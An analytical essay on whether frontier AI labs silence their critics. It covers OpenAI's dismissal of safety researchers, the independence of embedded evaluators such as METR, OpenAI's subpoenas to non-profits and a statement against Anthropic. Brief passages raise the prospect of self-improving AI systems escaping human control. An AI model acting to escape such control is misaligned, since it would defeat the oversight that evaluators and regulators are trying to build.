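On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter a week later denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. Dent's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their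 dismissals in open letter* (2026) also reports that they warned of a "chilling" effect on employees.

OpenAI answered that, after an investigation, it had dismissed them for a "significant breach of trust" and not for raising safety concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who examined it.

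Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the information at issue is confidential. OpenAI may have been enforcing an ordinary duty of secrecy, and labs would share less with evaluators if employees could decide what to pass on. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if they were justified, because anyone who talks to an evaluator now has to consider what the company might later call a breach of trust.

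The three were employees, not outsiders who kept quiet, but their case affects outside scrutiny because evaluators can't ask about problems they have never heard of. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". If they stop helping, even an evaluator who doesn't self-censor could write an honest report that misses the most important problem. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell embedded evaluators, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

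### Standards that evaluators set for themselves

Under its policy, METR judges conflicts of interest by what a reasonable outsider would think, the test that Bak-Coleman borrowed. METR says it tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses the rest in the relevant assessment. This works well when one person has the conflict. An evaluator married to a lab employee, for instance, can leave the project to a colleague.

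It works less well for the need for access, which the whole organisation shares. If a reasonable outsider learned that METR had avoided comparing labs, partly to stay on good terms with them, they might well trust its report less as a guide to which lab is safest. METR disclosed this, as its policy requires, so readers can allow for the omission, but the disclosure doesn't give them the missing comparison.

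The AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR belongs, has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If every evaluator did the same, readers could see which labs grant real freedom and which insist on a veto, without searching the footnotes of each report. METR helped develop the standard, and people who do this work probably know which conditions matter. But no lab has to accept the conditions, and evaluators who want access badly enough may not insist on them.

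The Forum's open letter on independence could help with that problem if the Forum's members acted together. A single group that refuses to work under a veto may lose the project to a less demanding rival. If every member refused, a lab that wanted a respected evaluator would have to drop the veto or look outside the Forum. The letter can't settle whether the members are independent enough, which Bak-Coleman disputes.

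Evaluators could also leave themselves less discretion over what they report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. An evaluator who has agreed to give a verdict on each of ten claims can't quietly drop the most embarrassing one. A lab could, however, decline to make a claim it expects to fail.

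Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public, so that safety standards don't have to rest on judgements nobody else can check. It would then matter less whether an evaluator had the courage to criticise a lab, because other readers could make the criticisms the evaluator had left out. Labs would still have to keep some of the evidence secret, to protect their technology or to avoid helping attackers.

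### Access as a legal right

Even with these standards, a lab can end the arrangement. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Someone at METR wrote in an online discussion that labs' willingness to share access and information limited this work more than METR's capacity did. If so, firmer rights of access would help more than hiring more people.

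Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike evaluators in the current programmes, a bank supervisor works for a public authority, and the bank can't send the supervisor home over a critical report. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. But those commitments are voluntary, and California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't require labs to admit evaluators either.

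A law could give qualified evaluators the right to see certain models and records, and to publish their conclusions after removing genuine secrets. Under such a law, METR would not have needed to let companies withdraw silently, and would have had less reason to avoid comparing them. Evaluators would still want some goodwill from the labs, because staff could answer questions helpfully or do only what the law required.

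The law would also have to settle who chooses the evaluator. Suppose there are three qualified groups, and each has an independent 50% chance of judging a lab's safeguards adequate. A lab assigned one at random passes half the time. If it can find out their views beforehand and pick the most favourable, it passes unless all three would fail it, so its chance rises to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. This happens even if every evaluator reports candidly. But evaluators would soon learn that lenient groups get more work, which gives them a new reason to censor themselves.

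A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the labs. METR already has a technical assistance contract with a public authority, the European AI Office, but says the contract provides only a small part of its income. Without a law, a lab could partly solve the problem by signing a multi-year agreement that bars it from cancelling over what the evaluator publishes.

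## Who criticises the labs openly, and what happens to them

Frontier labs receive a lot of public criticism. In November 2026, more than a thousand people signed a statement against Anthropic. Such criticism counts against the claim that dependence keeps outsiders quiet only if the critics themselves need something from the labs.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

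Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three more specific charges from the Center. It says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also says that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, said at the stock exchange the next day that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

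The signers acted when Anthropic had more to offer than ever. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Many of its newly rich employees plan to give money away, and the Center had no published policy against accepting gifts from them, so it may have given up some large donations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Hopes of money and jobs clearly haven't silenced that whole movement, but they may have silenced the people in it who have such hopes.

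### Who signed

The public list had 92 names on launch day. Most signers gave a job title, so we can sort them by career position.

| Position | Signers |
|---|---|
| Full professor | 24 |
| Emeritus professor | 11 |
| Associate professor | 7 |
| Assistant professor | 2 |
| Student or postdoctoral researcher | 0 |
| Others, mostly founders, executives, campaigners and authors | 48 |

Of the 44 professors, 35 were full or emeritus. Many also work in fields where people are less likely to need a lab's help: at least ten are in mathematics or statistics, seven in philosophy and four in law.

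The two assistant professors who signed are unusual among young academics. Stephen Casper had already promised never to work for a Big Tech company, and David Krueger also runs his own organisation, Evitable. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and several other full-time campaigners against the labs also signed.

Some signers may have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival lab, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's closed ones. They are free to speak partly because they don't need Anthropic, but readers should allow for their interests as they would for a grantee's.

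We would expect this list if dependence silenced younger researchers, but also if the organisers had simply invited famous people, who tend to be old. Signatures rose quickly after the launch, from about 430 by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) to more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks). The later signers could include hundreds of students, but the total doesn't show how many.

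A full breakdown of signatories by age would not be enough to show self-censorship. We would also need to know how many junior researchers the organisers reached, and how many of those agreed with the text. In an invented example, 60 senior academics and 12 students sign. The organisers may have reached few students, few of those they reached may have agreed with the text, or some who agreed may have chosen not to sign.

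| Group | Invited | Agreed with the text | Signed | Share of those agreeing who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior academics | 500 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Students, if the organisers invited few | 100 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Students, if few agreed | 500 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Students, if many agreed but stayed silent | 500 | 200 | 12 | 6% |

Only the last row gives any sign of self-censorship, and even there, some of the students might have thought their names would add nothing to a list of Nobel laureates. The Center could help by publishing how many people it invited at each career stage and asking those who declined why they did.

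A few signers have explained why they signed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of having "two faces", because its executives warn of extinction in public while boasting to investors about the same technology. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" else.

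People who decline to sign a statement rarely announce it, and they may have reasons other than fear. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for taking bold stands and building a relatively strong safety culture, but also calls it deeply disappointing at times. He thinks it can be the best of the available labs and still fall short of what the situation requires. Someone with that view might find the statement too one-sided to sign, even if they never wanted anything from Anthropic.

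### When employees signed anonymously

Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", allowed people to sign without giving their names publicly. Published in July 2026, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. All its signers worked at companies building frontier models. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signers, 267 people, were anonymous.

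The letter doesn't show that a quarter of its signers were afraid of their employers. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). An Anthropic engineer had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with the chief executive. Some people might have wanted to avoid online abuse or calls from journalists. Others might have worried about a future employer, or not wanted outsiders to think they were speaking for the company.

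The list gives an employer for its anonymous signers, so a better test is to compare the companies. If a far larger share of Meta's signers than Anthropic's hid their names, that would suggest that people's fears depended on where they worked. Similar rates across the companies would suggest more general reasons, such as privacy.

Some people who signed the letter by name later left their labs, but it is hard to attribute their departures to the letter. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers in the autumn. Wang had signed by name, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist. Jacob Coxon signed while at Anthropic and left voluntarily in September.

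For outsiders, the comparison is limited because the July letter criticised no particular company, while the November statement condemned one by name. The November statement's online form also requires a full name. If the organisers had checked signers' identities privately and let them appear as, say, "doctoral student in computer science", the share of students choosing anonymity, compared with the share of professors, could have provided some evidence about fear.

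### OpenAI's subpoenas

The best-documented action by a frontier lab against outside critics began in August 2025, when OpenAI started sending subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to non-profits that had criticised it. It sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

One was Encode, an AI safety group that opposed the restructuring and helped draft California's Senate Bill 53. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, one addressed to Encode and the other to Calvin personally. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces an account in which Calvin describes a sheriff's deputy knocking on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill.

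Tyler Johnston was the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man came to Johnston's home with legal documents on the evening of 19 August. Johnston later said that OpenAI wanted to know which former employees and congressional offices he had spoken to, and what former employees had been told. Such demands could also discourage people inside a lab from talking to its critics.

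At least seven non-profits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. Six had no part in Musk's lawsuit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief. Reporters who read some of the subpoenas found demands for donor information and for all communications mentioning Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Recipients said insurers had refused to cover them. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

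OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was trying to intimidate anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said Encode had sided with Musk early on, and OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver subpoenas, and that OpenAI had only submitted comments on Senate Bill 53, not opposed it. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode and had nothing to do with the bill. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext.

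Musk's lawsuit reasonably explains OpenAI's questions about Musk, and perhaps those about Meta, a competitor. It is a much weaker explanation for why OpenAI would want Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. OpenAI may have had a real legal purpose and also welcomed the pressure on its critics. In either case, answering a subpoena takes a far larger share of a one-person organisation's time and money than sending one takes of a large company's.

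Calvin kept quiet about the subpoenas for about two months, until the governor had signed Senate Bill 53. He said he hadn't wanted to distract attention from the bill. This is a rare first-hand account of someone withholding criticism of a frontier lab, but under the counterfactual test it isn't self-censorship caused by dependence, because needing something from OpenAI wasn't his reason for keeping quiet.

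The subpoenas don't seem to have silenced either man for long. Johnston signed the November statement against Anthropic, and Calvin was still arguing publicly about AI legislation in October 2026. But both campaign on AI for a living, and a professor might be easier to deter.

A critic who refuses a lab's money can still be subpoenaed. One who hopes for that money has a second reason to be careful. The OpenAI Foundation, which emerged from OpenAI's restructuring, shares all but one board member with the company. It can give large grants, but doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that the subpoenas and this structure have together unsettled the leaders of other non-profits. Their unease is understandable, but it isn't evidence that any of them has dropped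 a criticism.

### Attacks on critics in 2026

The reaction to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that some penalties for criticising a lab come from outside it. He left with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). Social media users responded with long threads claiming to expose former employees, organisations and public figures who had warned about AI (Johnston, 2026). Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups helped to spread these attacks.

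This is Johnston's side of the story, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him a year earlier. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise the risks of AI, and that they deserve scepticism. He also notes that some of the attackers accused people who warned about AI of trying to entrench the power of OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who criticises the labs may therefore face abuse from people who also dislike the labs. This could make a student reluctant to speak even if every lab promised never to hold criticism against an applicant.

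### How well documented are the penalties?

The evidence varies across four named cases in which outside critics may have suffered for their criticism. In two, it includes documents that journalists have seen: the OpenAI subpoenas, and the email in which New America's president warned Barry Lynn about endangering the think tank's funding. Both sides agree that Joan Donovan's project at Harvard closed, but Donovan attributes the closure to Meta's influence and Harvard denies this. The evidence that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen is mainly the artist's own account.

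The company's motive is uncertain in all four cases. The subpoenas, for example, prove that OpenAI demanded information from its critics, but not that it did so to punish them.

None of the four cases involves a frontier lab taking a grant, model access or a job offer away from a named outsider because of criticism. The argument about dependence mainly concerns such losses. Researchers have reported that OpenAI and Anthropic suspended accounts during safety tests, but the reports give no names or dates, so outsiders can't check whether the companies were reacting to criticism or just enforcing their rules on jailbreaks.

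When a lab refuses someone a grant or job, it leaves little record of its reasons, but someone who receives a subpoena can show it to a journalist. A count of known cases will therefore include most legal threats but miss most refusals.

Other cases suggest that labs tolerate criticism. Anthropic gave METR more information soon after METR's harsh October review, and OpenAI still chose METR for its embedded programme. When Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill came under attack in October 2026, Amodei responded to Calvin in an exchange that Mowshowitz covers. A reply from a chief executive is worth less than access to a model, but it shows that a lab may choose to argue with a critic in public.

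These better outcomes may depend on the critic being well known. If Anthropic had cut off METR after the October review, journalists would have asked why. A doctoral student whose credits ran out after an unflattering paper would not get that attention, so the student can learn little about the risk from METR's experience.

### What critics say with and without access

Critics who need nothing from a lab tend to be blunter than those who work with it, and to criticise different things.

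| Critic | Main target | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the November statement | Anthropic's strategy, lobbying and reputation | Public documents |
| METR, in its October review | The evidence and methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports | Internal information from Anthropic |
| Jacob Coxon, on resigning | The race to build self-improving AI | Experience as an employee |

The difference between the first two rows may reflect different aims rather than fear. METR's task was only to review a risk report, while the signers wanted to influence the public just before a share sale. But METR would lose much more than the signers would if it said publicly that Anthropic should stop.

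Critics without access also rely on people who have it. The Future of Life Institute's case against Anthropic draws on a leaked investor presentation from 2023, the company's prospectus and METR's findings. In the prospectus, Anthropic discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that the company may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The institute also cites METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development. METR needed inside information from Anthropic to make that independent estimate. If evaluators lost their access, the bluntest critics would lose some of their best evidence.

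Second-hand evidence can become less exact as people repeat it. The institute writes that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement has sped up "AI development", which readers could easily take to mean the whole industry, but METR's report was about Anthropic's own work. Aguirre also says that most experts expect humans to lose control of AI systems that improve themselves, but he cites no survey. An evaluator with access to a lab would probably have to defend such claims more carefully, because the lab's staff would object to anything they could show to be wrong.

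Former employees can supply some of the information that outsiders lack. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites former Anthropic staff to support its claim that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. According to the post, Anthropic backed down only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If such clauses keep former employees quiet, even outside critics who are not afraid to speak lose a source of information.

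The clearest gap is in comparisons between labs, because METR avoided them and the Future of Life Institute, which ranks the labs, lacks METR's access. In the institute's summer 2026 safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three companies that received failing grades were xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came last.

Tegmark, who chairs the institute, made a different comparison in November, calling Anthropic the "most guilty" of all the AI companies with regard to recursive self-improvement. The two judgements are compatible, since a company can have better safety practices than xAI and still do more to speed up a dangerous technology. But comparing how much each lab has automated its own research, and how well each monitors the AI systems doing it, would require inside knowledge of several labs. METR has had some of that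 knowledge, as have researchers who have worked at two or more labs, but those researchers might want to return to one of them.
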